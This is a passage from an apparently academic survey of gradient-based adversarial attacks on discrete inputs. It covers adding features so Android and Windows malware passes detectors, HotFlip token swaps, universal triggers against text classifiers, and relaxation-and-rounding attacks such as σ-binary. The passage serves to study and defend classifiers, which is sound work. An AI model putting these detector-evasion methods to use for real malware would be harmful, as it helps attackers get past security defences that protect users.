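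On a standard classifier of handwritten digits, the attack produced the chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The method suits these images because they are nearly black and white, so full intensity is an ordinary pixel value.

A small example in the same paper suggests that a gradient can miss useful changes to binary inputs. Papernot and colleagues trained a two-input network to output 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the first input at 1, the output jumps from 0.11 to 0.95 as the second rises from 0.37 to 0.43. The derivative is large near this jump but small when either input is close to 0. It is therefore small at the binary input (1, 0), even though flipping the second entry would change the answer.

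### Adding features to malware

Grosse and colleagues adapted the saliency method to the DREBIN apps. Their networks output two probabilities, $F_0$ for benign and $F_1$ for malicious, and the attacker wants a malicious app to be classified as benign. Since the two add up to 1, ranking features by the derivative of $F_0$ gives the same order as ranking them by saliency. The gradient of the usual loss $-\ln F_1$ also gives this order, because it equals the derivative of $F_0$ divided by $F_1$, and $F_1$ is the same for every feature.

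The attack repeats four steps:

1. Compute the derivative of $F_0$ with respect to every entry of the current vector.
2. Among the absent features that the attacker may add, find the one with the largest derivative. If that derivative isn't positive, give up.
3. Change this entry from 0 to 1.
4. Run the network on the new vector. Stop if the answer is now "benign" or if the attack has added 20 features. Otherwise return to the first step.

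The attacker may not remove features and may add only those that come from an app's manifest, about 234,000 of the 545,333. These restrictions are meant to keep the app working. Grosse and colleagues chose the limit of 20 additions based on the sizes of real apps. With 20 additions, an average malicious app reaches 82 features, and a quarter of malicious apps already have more than 83. The researchers measured the limit in the L1 norm rather than the L-infinity norm, the usual choice for images, because the L-infinity norm can't limit how many binary features change.

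The attack recomputes the derivatives after each addition because one feature can change the effect of another. Suppose a detector's score is

$$s = 2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + x_3 - 2x_1x_2 - 2.5,$$

and a positive score means "benign". The last product could arise because the first two features carry much the same evidence. Starting from (0, 0, 0), the derivatives are (2, 1.5, 1). An attacker who adds the top two features at once gets a score of −1, and the app still looks malicious. An attacker who adds only the first feature and then recomputes finds that the second feature's derivative has dropped to −0.5, while the third feature's is still 1. Adding the third gives a score of 0.5, and the app now passes as benign.

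An attacker changing pixels can deal with this by taking smaller steps, but Grosse and colleagues note that binary entries don't allow smaller steps. Recomputing the gradient after each flip corrects the ranking for the next flip, but it doesn't undo a bad flip.

They ran the attack on 35 networks, which differed in their layers and in the share of malware in each training batch. The share of correctly detected malware that passed as benign after the attack ranged from 35.31% to 84.05%. (Their text gives the lower end as 50%, but their table of results lists three networks below that.) These extremes, and some networks between them, were:

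| Neurons per layer | Malware in training batches | Misclassified after attack | Average additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 10 | 40% | 35.31% | 17.79 |
| 10, 10 | 40% | 55.88% | 16.12 |
| 200, 200 | 30% | 63.08% | 14.52 |
| 200, 200 | 10% | 78.28% | 10.99 |
| 10, 10 | 50% | 84.05% | 11.48 |

The network with two layers of 200 neurons, trained on data that was 30% malware, classified 98.35% of unaltered apps correctly. Adding 14.5 features to an average malicious app increases its number of features by about a quarter but changes fewer than 3 in every 100,000 entries of the vector.

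Grosse and colleagues found no rule connecting a network's layers to its resistance to attack. In their tests, more malware in the training data tended to help, but there were exceptions. For example, the network with two layers of 10 neurons was among the more resistant at 40% malware and the least resistant of all at 50%.

Training the network on fewer features usually made it easier to fool. In the worst case, a network trained only on manifest features misclassified 99% of the malware after the attack. When Grosse and colleagues kept only the features most informative about the label, up to 1,600 of them, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time and needed to add about 12.5 features. They explain that each remaining feature then has more influence on the output. Large weights caused the same problem in Lowd and Meek's logistic regression.

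### Swapping one word for another

In text, an attacker can't flip entries one at a time, because each position must hold exactly one token. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, adapted the ranking to token swaps, which they call flips. The formula is the one for categorical records, with derivatives in place of weights. If position $i$ holds token $a$, replacing it with $b$ changes the loss by about

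$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

Within one position, the second term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which replacement ranks first. It matters when the attacker compares positions, because removing one word may do more damage than removing another.

If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the two tokens and $\nabla_{e_i} L$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$, the chain rule gives the same estimate in another form:

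$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L.$$

Take a model with two-dimensional embeddings, a current word at (0.2, 0.5) and a gradient of (1.5, −0.8) at its position:

| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from current word | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.68 |
| B | (0.1, −0.3) | (−0.1, −0.8) | 0.49 |
| C | (1.0, 1.5) | (0.8, 1.0) | 0.40 |

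The attacker tries candidate A first. The attacker uses the gradient only to score the embeddings of real words, so the result is always a valid input and needs no rounding. PGD would instead move the embedding in the direction of the gradient, which here points towards larger first coordinates and smaller second ones.

Estimating the effects of swaps from the gradient takes far less computation than testing them exactly. A text of 20 words and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow 20 × 29,999 = 599,980 single swaps, so exact testing would take 599,980 runs of the model. The estimate needs only one backward pass, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of ways to explain language models. That pass gives the gradient at all 20 positions, and scoring the swaps then takes only fast multiplications and additions.

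### Several swaps at once

An attacker often needs more than one swap, but the 20-word text allows about 171 billion ways to swap two words. A greedy attacker makes the swap with the highest estimate, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead use beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts and drops the lowest-scoring ones at each step. A text's score is the sum of the estimates for its swaps, each computed just before the swap is made. With $b$ texts in the beam and at most $r$ swaps, the search needs on the order of $br$ forward and backward passes. Testing every swap exactly would multiply this number by the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary.

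Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip mainly on a model that reads text character by character and sorts news items into four topics. The attacker kept 10 texts in the beam and could swap, insert or delete up to 10% of the characters. HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of swaps, because every later character in the word moves one place to the right. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when they counted only wrong answers with at least 0.9 confidence. When they lowered the required confidence to 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

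Changing a single letter of the word "mood" in a news item about Soweto switched the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. Such changes hardly affected human judges, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on original items and 85.71% on altered ones.

Misspellings work because this kind of model builds a representation for any string of letters. Changing "local" to "loral" moved the word's representation close to those of "moral" and "coral". A model with a fixed vocabulary would treat "loral" as an unknown word, which loses information but doesn't make the word look like one with a different meaning.

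Swapping whole words without changing what a text says is harder. For a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech. They also left very common words such as "the" alone and didn't swap a word for another form of itself. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. This low number depends at least as much on the rules as on the classifier. Kuleshov and colleagues replaced about 10% of the words with near-synonyms and had far more success against other text classifiers.

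### How good is the ranking?

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, compared several ways of using the estimate against a classifier of abusive comments. They counted how many characters each had to swap before the classifier stopped calling a comment toxic:

| Method | Average swaps, all comments | Average swaps, easier 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| Greedy search | 13.8 | 2.24 |
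| Beam search, 5 texts | 4.6 | 2.18 |
| Beam search, 10 texts | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| Beam search with extra checks | 3.2 | 1.66 |

On the easier comments, an attack that follows the gradient needs about a tenth as many swaps as one that chooses at random. Beam search barely improves on greedy search for these comments. Almost all of its advantage comes from the remaining 15% or so, which are mostly repeated profanities. Judging from the averages, greedy search needed about 79 swaps on those comments, and a beam of 10 texts needed about 18.

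The estimate isn't guaranteed to be right, so Gil and colleagues also ran the model on many of the leading candidates. This took nearly three times as long per comment as the beam of 10 texts.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compares the gradient's ranking of candidate tokens with their true ranking. The gradient ranks the best token first only 9% of the time, but places it in the top ten 58% of the time. A random ordering of 30,000 tokens would place it there about 0.03% of the time, so the gradient is very good at shortening the list of candidates even though it is poor at picking the best one.

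A straight-line estimate becomes less accurate farther from the point where the attacker computes it. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that language models handle badly, restricts its search to nearby embeddings for this reason. In the example with three candidates, the estimate is most reliable for A, which is 0.41 from the current word, and least reliable for C, which is 1.28 away. Searching only nearby words makes the estimates more accurate but may exclude the most damaging swap.

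The estimate can also be used in defence. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) deals with people who train their own model on the written reasoning of someone else's model. One of its methods uses HotFlip's formula to find the token replacements in that reasoning that would most harm the performance of a model trained on it.

### One phrase for every input

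Lowd and Meek's good words worked on any message because each word has a fixed weight in a linear filter. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so a swap that works in one text may fail in another. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short phrases, which they called universal triggers, that work on almost any text.

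The attacker begins with a meaningless phrase, attaches it to a batch of texts, and computes the loss for the wrong answer they want. They then average the gradient at each position of the phrase over the batch and rank replacements by HotFlip's formula. The best replacement has the lowest value, because the attacker wants this loss to fall. Beam search combines the leading candidates for each position and compares the resulting phrases by their actual loss on the batch, so the gradient estimate again only narrows the choice.

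A three-word trigger cut one film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word cut it to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded words that express praise or criticism, so the triggers didn't work simply by adding negative opinions.

Single words did even more damage in a test of reasoning. The models read two sentences and had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. When the second sentence did follow, putting "nobody" in front of it cut one model's accuracy from 89.49% to 0.03%. Accuracy fell from 90.88% to 0.50% on a model that Wallace and colleagues had not used in the search. The word "championship", which denies nothing, also pushed accuracy below 1% on all three models they tested. This is clearer evidence of error than the result for "nobody", which may change what a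 sentence claims, so that "contradiction" isn't clearly a wrong answer.

When the correct answer was already "contradiction", the best triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues connect this to known biases in the training data, where certain words are associated with certain answers. These words resemble the spurious words that Kuleshov and colleagues describe, but the patterns come from how people built the dataset rather than from chance in a small sample, so collecting more data in the same way wouldn't remove them.

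Triggers found this way usually read as nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes this to the search updating each word separately, and notes that later methods generate the whole phrase together. A human reader can easily spot nonsense, but that doesn't matter if only a machine reads the text.

### One-token tests of sparse autoencoders

Researchers now use the same ranking to test tools for understanding language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a language model's internal activations into a much longer vector with only a few non-zero entries. Each entry is supposed to stand for a concept that people can name, so the non-zero entries should show what the model is representing. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) asked how much these entries change when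 an attacker replaces or adds one token in the text.

Their search is adapted from one that uses the same gradient ranking of token swaps to test language models' safety training.

Li and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of concepts that are active before and after the change. Overlap is a count, so it moves in jumps and has no useful gradient. They therefore used the gradients of a smooth substitute to pick promising tokens, then judged those tokens by the real overlap. The text attacks use similar checks, but here the gradient is for the substitute rather than the quantity the attacker cares about.

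In Li and colleagues' main experiment, on the language model Gemma2-9B, a single token cut the overlap with the original text's concepts to roughly 20–30%. One token also nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text's concepts when the goal was to imitate that text. The attack could switch chosen concepts on or off for over 60% of them, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a concept off. It consistently failed to switch on the concepts with the lowest activation, probably because many of these never become active for any text. Most of these results are averages over all positions in the text, so an attacker who picks the best position should do better.

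One test of whether the language model itself had changed used a simple classifier, trained on the model's activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as positive sentiment. After the attack, the classifier missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, so the activations still carried the broad topic or tone. The test does not show whether finer details had changed.

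It is harder to say how much the description should change. Li and colleagues assume that a small edit makes a small difference to meaning, but a single token can change the meaning a lot, as in Ebrahimi and colleagues' example of an unacceptable swap, "good" for "bad". Many of the test texts have only 10 to 20 tokens, so one token can be a tenth of the text. Using synonyms avoids most of this problem. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, without trying to cause damage, the overlap still fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and autoencoder, but none of the individually chosen concepts switched on or off. So even harmless edits change the overall list of active concepts, while switching an individual concept requires a search for the right token.

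## Can a continuous perturbation be rounded to a valid input?

HotFlip and the attack on the DREBIN apps move from one valid input to another and use the gradient only to choose the move. Other attacks let every entry take any value between 0 and 1, adjust these values with ordinary gradient steps, and convert the result into a valid input only at the end. Optimisation researchers call this a relaxation because it drops the requirement that entries be whole numbers.

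Rounding undid the attack on the toy spam filter because the L-infinity budget kept every entry within 0.1 of its original value. Without that budget, an entry can change from 0 to 1.

### Four update rules for binary features

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, adapted FGSM and PGD to a detector of Windows malware. Its input has 22,761 binary entries, one for each system function that a program may call. The attacker may add features but not remove any. Al-Dujaili and colleagues wanted the rules for adversarial training, but each rule also works as an attack:

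1. FGSM with deterministic rounding repeats the FGSM step $k$ times, clipping every entry to the range from 0 to 1. It then sets an entry to 1 if it exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.
2. FGSM with randomised rounding takes the same steps but draws a separate threshold for each entry, uniformly between 0 and 1. An entry at 0.3 therefore becomes 1 with probability 0.3.
3. Bit gradient ascent never uses fractions. At each step it flips every entry whose estimated gain, $(1-2x_j)\,\partial L/\partial x_j$, is at least $\|\nabla_x L\|_2/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of entries. This threshold is the root mean square of the derivatives.
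4. Bit coordinate ascent flips only the entry with the largest estimated gain at each step.

All four rules restore any original feature that a step has removed. The two FGSM rules then keep whichever of the rounded and original vectors has the higher loss, and the two bit rules keep the highest-loss vector they have visited.

Suppose a program has the first of four features, so its vector is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the derivatives of the loss are (−0.1, 0.8, 0.3, −0.5) everywhere. The best attack adds the second and third features. With 50 steps of 0.02, the settings that Al-Dujaili and colleagues used, the rules give:

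| Rule | Final vector | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, deterministic rounding | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.1 |
| FGSM, randomised rounding | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.1 |
| Bit gradient ascent | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.8 |
| Bit coordinate ascent | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.1 |

Under FGSM, the second and third entries rise to 1, and clipping keeps the fourth at 0. The first entry falls to 0, but the rule restores it to 1. Both kinds of rounding give the same result because no entry ends at a fraction. If the attack stopped after 20 steps, the second and third entries would both be at 0.4. Deterministic rounding would return the original program, while randomised rounding would add both features 16% of the time and neither 36% of the time. On a real network, entries can also end at fractions after 50 steps, because a derivative may change sign along the way.

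For bit gradient ascent, the threshold is about 0.50, so only the second feature qualifies. More steps don't help, because the derivatives never change in this example.

Bit coordinate ascent adds the second feature and then the third. At the third step, the largest remaining gain is 0.1, from removing the first feature, so the rule removes that feature and immediately restores it, which does no harm here. But if the first derivative were −0.9, the rule would remove and restore the first feature at every step and never add anything. Features that strongly suggest malware have large negative derivatives like this, and a malicious program is likely to contain some of these features.

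This flaw may partly explain why bit coordinate ascent was much less effective than the first three rules. An undefended network missed 8.1% of malicious programs before any attack, 99.7% after the attack under each of the first three rules, and 41.7% under bit coordinate ascent. Grosse and colleagues' method also adds one feature at a time, but it considers only features that the attacker may add, and it too raised the miss rate to 99.7%.

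None of the four rules includes a limit on the number of flips. Bit coordinate ascent can't add more than 50 features in 50 steps, but the others can add thousands. The 99.7% therefore doesn't show that small changes are enough to fool the detector.

One way to limit a continuous perturbation is to relax the limit on flips too. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that for binary features, the squared Euclidean length of a change equals the number of flips, so a bound on length can replace a bound on flips. The two are equal only for whole flips. A squared length of 9 allows nine flips, but it also allows 900 entries to change by 0.1 each.

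### What is lost in rounding

Suppose an attack raises 20 absent features to 0.3 each. Deterministic rounding with a threshold of 0.5 removes all 20, while randomised rounding keeps six on average, and usually between two and ten. In a linear model, randomised rounding preserves the shift in the score on average, whereas deterministic rounding loses all of it. If the 20 features were at 0.6, deterministic rounding would add all of them, which may be far more than the attacker needs. Randomised rounding would add about 12, but not necessarily the 12 most useful.

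A bound in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) shows when rounding is cheap. The paper is about attackers who tamper with training data by choosing whole-number weights, but the inequality holds for any sufficiently smooth function. If $F$ is the quantity the attacker wants to minimise, $w$ the fractional solution and $\hat{w}$ the rounded one, then

$$F(\hat{w}) - F(w) \le \nabla F(w) \cdot (\hat{w} - w) + \frac{\xi}{2}\,\|\hat{w} - w\|_2^2,$$

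where $\xi$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. Rounding 20 entries from 0.3 to 0 gives a squared distance of 1.8, while rounding them from 0.02 gives 0.008. Rounding therefore costs little if the optimisation ends close to whole numbers, and a suitable penalty can push it there.

### The σ-binary attack

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, designed the σ-binary attack around this problem. It minimises a loss that is low when the detector answers "benign", plus a smooth approximation to the number of flips, divided by the number of features. For a change $\delta$, the approximation is

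$$\tilde{d}_H = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}.$$

Each term is 0 for an unchanged entry and close to 1 for a full flip if $\sigma$ is small. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a change of 0.1 already costs 0.5 and a change of 0.3 costs 0.9, so there is little to gain from stopping partway. Other penalties treat the 20 fractional changes quite differently:

| Penalty | 20 entries raised to 0.3 | 6 entries raised to 1 |
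|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 norm | 1.8 | 6 |
| L1 norm | 6 | 6 |
| Smooth count, $\sigma = 0.01$ | 18 | 5.9 |

The squared L2 norm favours spreading the change over many entries rather than concentrating it, as the smooth count does. The attack also resets very small changes to zero, raising the cut-off when the current vector fools the detector and lowering it when it doesn't.

The loss is $\max(z_1 - z_0, -\kappa)$, where $z_1$ and $z_0$ are the detector's raw scores for "malicious" and "benign" and $\kappa$ is a confidence margin. It stops falling once the benign score leads by $\kappa$. The attack starts with a small $\kappa$ and, once the loss settles, varies it between a negative and a positive limit. When $\kappa$ is negative, crossing the class boundary no longer lowers the loss, so the penalty on changes pulls the vector back towards the original. A positive $\kappa$ pushes the vector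 further across the boundary. Moving back and forth near the boundary produces many fractional vectors to round, and the attack keeps the successful binary vector with the fewest flips.

To round a vector, the attack uses what Jafari and Shameli-Sendi call prioritised binary rounding. It starts from the original input and sorts the features by how far the optimisation moved them, leaving out those that barely moved. It then flips them one at a time in this order, runs the detector after each flip, and stops as soon as the detector classifies the input as benign. The paper's description also mentions each feature's importance to the detector, but its printed algorithm sorts only by the size of the change.

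Suppose a program has a score of −1.4, a positive score means "benign", and four absent features have weights 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The optimisation raises these features to 0.7, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.1, which brings the score to about 0.06. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the first feature, and the score drops to −0.4. Randomised rounding succeeds if it keeps at least two of the first three features, which happens 52% of the time. Prioritised rounding adds the first feature, but the detector still classifies the program as malicious, so it adds the second and stops with a score of 0.5. Prioritised rounding is a form of one-at-a-time selection that ranks features by optimising them all together rather than by using a single gradient.

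Jafari and Shameli-Sendi compared the rounding methods on Malscan, a collection of 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, using the 10,000 most common DREBIN-style features. They rounded the output of two attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the change with the smallest Euclidean length, while σ-zero, an earlier attack, looks for the fewest changed entries. The success rates below have no limit on the number of flips:

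| Network | Carlini–Wagner, prioritised | Carlini–Wagner, next best | σ-zero, prioritised | σ-zero, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 49.45% | 100% | 94.88% |
| Trained against FGSM with randomised rounding | 68.36% | 26.10% | 85.95% | 78.64% |
| Trained against a mixture of attacks | 65.37% | 37.18% | 92.56% | 81.31% |
| Trained against a mixture, with a second network that flags altered inputs | 36.82% | 8.25% | 79.64% | 69.91% |

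Prioritised rounding adds 28 to 51 percentage points to the Carlini–Wagner attack but only 5 to 11 to σ-zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes many small fractional changes and stops just past the decision boundary, so rounding easily undoes it. On all three defended networks, σ-zero with the next-best rounding did better than Carlini–Wagner with prioritised rounding, so the choice of what to minimise mattered more there than the choice of rounding method.

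PGD doesn't minimise the size of its changes, and it goes further past the boundary. With Euclidean-length steps and prioritised rounding, it succeeded on 79.90% to 91.75% of apps against the defended networks. The full σ-binary attack did better than all of these.

Some of prioritised rounding's advantage comes from the extra information it gets by running the detector after every flip. The other two methods convert the whole vector without running the detector. An attacker could also run randomised rounding repeatedly and keep the best result. In the four-feature example, at least one of five draws would succeed about 98% of the time.

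### Optimising probabilities for categories

A categorical field has no natural halfway point between two values, but an attacker can give each value a probability and optimise the probabilities. Xu, He and colleagues (2023) do this for every feature of an input in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, first released in 2022. They search for probabilities that maximise the average loss, subject to a limit on how many features are likely to change. They then draw samples from these probabilities, and each sample is a valid input that needs no rounding.

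The limit on changes needs a smooth substitute. If feature $i$ keeps its original value with probability $p_i$, the expected number of changes is $\sum_i (1 - p_i)$. Xu and colleagues instead use $\sum_i -\ln p_i$ and penalise any excess over a chosen level $\zeta$. Since $-\ln p \geq 1 - p$, keeping this sum below $\zeta$ also keeps the expected number of changes below $\zeta$. The two are close when changes are unlikely, but a feature that changes with probability 0.99 adds 4.6 to the substitute and only 0.99 to the expected number. This makes the right $\zeta$ hard to choose in advance, so the attack tries several.

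Drawing a sample is a jump from one value to another, so it has no useful gradient either. Xu and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax, a standard smooth approximation to random sampling. It adds random noise $g_j$ to the logarithm of each probability $\pi_j$ and computes

$$\tilde{x}_j = \frac{\exp\left((\ln \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left((\ln \pi_v + g_v)/\tau\right)}.$$

The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each value has the largest entry with exactly its own probability. A lower temperature $\tau$ brings the result closer to a one-hot vector. For example, if three values have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and their noise is −0.3, 1.2 and 0.1, the result is (0.40, 0.51, 0.09) with $\tau = 1$ and (0.08, 0.92, 0.00) with $\tau = 0.1$. Because the formula is smooth, the attacker can compute how the loss changes with each probability.

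The number of model runs depends on how many steps and samples the attack uses, but not on how many features it may change. One dataset of intrusion-detection records has 20 features with 1,103 possible values each. Trying every combination of values for two chosen features takes about 1.2 million runs, and for three, over a billion.

Xu and colleagues compared their attack with two greedy searches on these records, on news texts altered by character, and on gene sequences with 60 features and five possible values. Both searches choose all the features to change at the start, one by their gradients and the other by testing single changes. They then pick the best value for each feature in turn. The table gives success rates and average running times:

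| Data | Changes allowed | Greedy, gradient ranking | Greedy, tested ranking | Probabilistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion records | 1 | 41.5%, 2.1 s | 66.1%, 35 s | 67.6%, 14 s |
| Intrusion records | 5 | 82.4%, 4.6 s | 91.2%, 43 s | 96.6%, 15 s |
| News | 1 | 32.4%, 0.35 s | 41.2%, 15 s | 46.3%, 16 s |
| News | 5 | 72.3%, 0.86 s | 86.6%, 16 s | 90.2%, 17 s |
| Genes | 1 | 61.7%, 0.03 s | 72.1%, 0.9 s | 72.1%, 3.3 s |
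| Genes | 5 | 80.5%, 0.04 s | 83.7%, 0.9 s | 92.9%, 3.0 s |

On the gene data, the probabilistic attack does no better than tested greedy search when only one change is possible, but nine points better with five changes. This fits the idea that optimising features together helps when their effects interact.

The probabilistic attack's five-point lead on news with a single change is harder to explain, because tested greedy search has already tried every single change. The lead probably comes from how each attack counts success. Tested greedy search submits only the change with the highest loss, and with four classes that change may not alter the predicted class even if another would. The probabilistic attack draws 100 samples for each $\zeta$ and succeeds if any sample within the limit fools the model. The greedy searches are also weaker than the attack by Grosse and colleagues, which ranks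 the features again after each change, and beam search, which keeps several candidates.

The attack consists of ordinary gradient steps, so it can process a batch of inputs in parallel, which makes it practical for adversarial training on the sampled inputs. On the news data, this training raised the error on unaltered texts from 8.70% to 14.62% but cut the error under the probabilistic attack from 80.75% to 49.50%. It also cut the error under HotFlip from 79.72% to 45.38%, compared with 60.07% for a model trained on HotFlip's own examples.

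On film reviews, where attackers could only use synonyms, the training cut an LSTM's error under the probabilistic attack from 92.26% to 33.90%. ASCC, a defence that trains on mixtures of synonym embeddings, had an error of 33.97%. The new method's lead means little because another table in the same paper gives its error as 35.46%. ASCC did slightly better under the other attacks. A larger $\zeta$ made the model more robust but less accurate on unaltered reviews. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the LSTM's error under the probabilistic attack from 40.2% to 36.9% but increased its error on unaltered reviews from 16.1% to 18.4%.

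### Distributions over whole texts

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used the same approach on language models. The attack stores a score for every vocabulary token at every position of a text and converts the scores into probabilities. At each position, the original token starts with a score of 12 or 15 and every other token starts with 0. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, these scores give the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%.

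During optimisation, the model's input at each position is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the smoothed Gumbel-softmax sample. The attack minimises the model's margin in favour of the correct answer, plus a fluency penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability and a penalty for text that drifts from the original meaning. The gradients of these penalties help choose the tokens, whereas a search over discrete swaps can only use such criteria to filter or rescore candidates. Published examples made without the fluency penalty contain broken words such as "accessrage".

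Guo and colleagues optimised the scores for 100 steps, then sampled up to 100 texts and stopped at the first that the model misclassified. The accuracy of the language model BERT fell from 95.1% to 2.5% on news topics and from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp reviews. BERT-Attack, an earlier attack that swaps words without using gradients, reduced accuracy on the news data to 10.6%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because BERT-Attack had no access to BERT's parameters.

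In a fairer test, they optimised the distributions on another model, GPT-2, and tried up to 1,000 sampled texts on BERT, using only BERT's answers. Accuracy on news fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries, compared with 213 for BERT-Attack. On Yelp, accuracy fell to 2.6%, lower than in the direct attack. The transferred attack could try ten times as many samples, and its texts were less similar to the originals.

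This attack does not limit the number of changed tokens, and it uses another neural network, rather than a person, to judge similarity. One published success replaces "no assigned value" with "varying assigned value". The task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and this change removes a negation, so the original answer may no longer be correct.

Sampling doesn't guarantee a valid input either. The attack may produce the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the model's tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found such mismatches in about 2% of tokens and measured accuracy after tokenizing the text again, so their results account for the mismatches.

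### When relaxation beats one-at-a-time selection

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* reports that greedy search outperformed relaxation, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found. With two changed words, its greedy search lowered a film-review classifier's accuracy by 75 percentage points, while its relaxed attack, the Gumbel Attack, lowered it by 25. The Gumbel Attack trains a network once to propose changes for any text, whereas Xu and colleagues optimise new probabilities for every input. Training once makes the Gumbel Attack the fastest method in the paper's comparison, even counting the training time, but the changes can't be optimised separately for each review. For a review padded to 400 words, with 500 candidate replacements, the greedy search needs about 1,400 model runs to change two words, and an attacker with time for that has little reason to use the Gumbel Attack.

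Relaxing each input separately is most useful when several changes interact, when each feature has many possible values, or when the attacker wants to add a smooth goal such as fluency. For one or two changes among few values, testing the options directly is simpler and at least as reliable. Ranking changes by the gradient is a strong choice when speed matters most. On the gene data with five changes, it took about an eightieth of the time of the probabilistic attack and still succeeded on 80% of inputs.

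Records that mix numerical and categorical features pose another difficulty, because the optimiser can achieve most of its objective by changing the numerical ones. *TabAttackBench* (2025) found that on data with mostly categorical features, some gradient attacks changed 72–99% of the numerical features and at most 1% of the categorical ones. Only PGD consistently changed categorical features, and it changed about half of them, which is far from sparse.

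Attackers can also combine the approaches. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes an attack that first runs a gradient method adapted to the rules of the data, then uses a slower evolutionary search on the inputs where the gradient method failed.

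## How are changes found when the gradient misleads or is missing?

Some changes work only in combination, and an attacker who considers one change at a time can miss them. Suppose an input lacks three features, the attacker may add two of them, and the additions raise the score of the wrong class by

$$2x_1 + 3\max(0,\ x_2 + x_3 - 1).$$

At the original input (0, 0, 0), the derivatives are (2, 0, 0). A greedy attacker adds the first feature and gains 2. Adding either of the other two alone gains nothing, so the attack stops there. Adding the second and third features together would have gained 3.

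The gradient is accurate here, because the second and third features do nothing alone. An attacker who runs the model on each flip separately therefore makes the same mistake. Beam search finds the pair only if it happens to keep one of the two features after the first step, despite its lack of gain. A relaxation that starts from the original input also has zero derivatives for both features, but the derivatives are 3 when both features are at 0.6, so a different starting point can lead to the pair. Testing every pair always works, but 10,000 features have about 50 million pairs.

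### Why the search is hard

Finding the best combination of changes is hard when the changes interact. Without interactions, as in a linear model, sorting the features by their individual gains finds the best ten out of 10,000 at once, even though there are $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose them.

Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for every instance of it would also solve a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove this for attacks that replace words. They start from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to exactly a given target. They imagine a classifier in which each word contributes a number to a sum, replacing the word removes its number, and the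 attacker does best when the sum is closest to the target. Finding the best attack would then solve the puzzle. (Their printed formula maximises the distance from the target, but the argument needs the smallest distance.)

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove a similar result for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. They start from the puzzle of deciding whether a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", can all hold at once, and turn each condition into a small tree. With 13 conditions, a tree outputs 1 if its condition holds and −13 if it fails. The total is 13 if every condition holds and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any fails, so any input with a positive score solves the puzzle. For such a model, it is therefore hard to find any input of the other class, even with no limit on the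 number of changes.

Both proofs concern worst cases, in which the classifier is built to encode a puzzle, and a trained classifier may be much easier to attack. The problem is also hard only if the number of permitted changes grows with the input. If the limit is always two, testing every pair is slow, but the number of tests grows only with the square of the number of features.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

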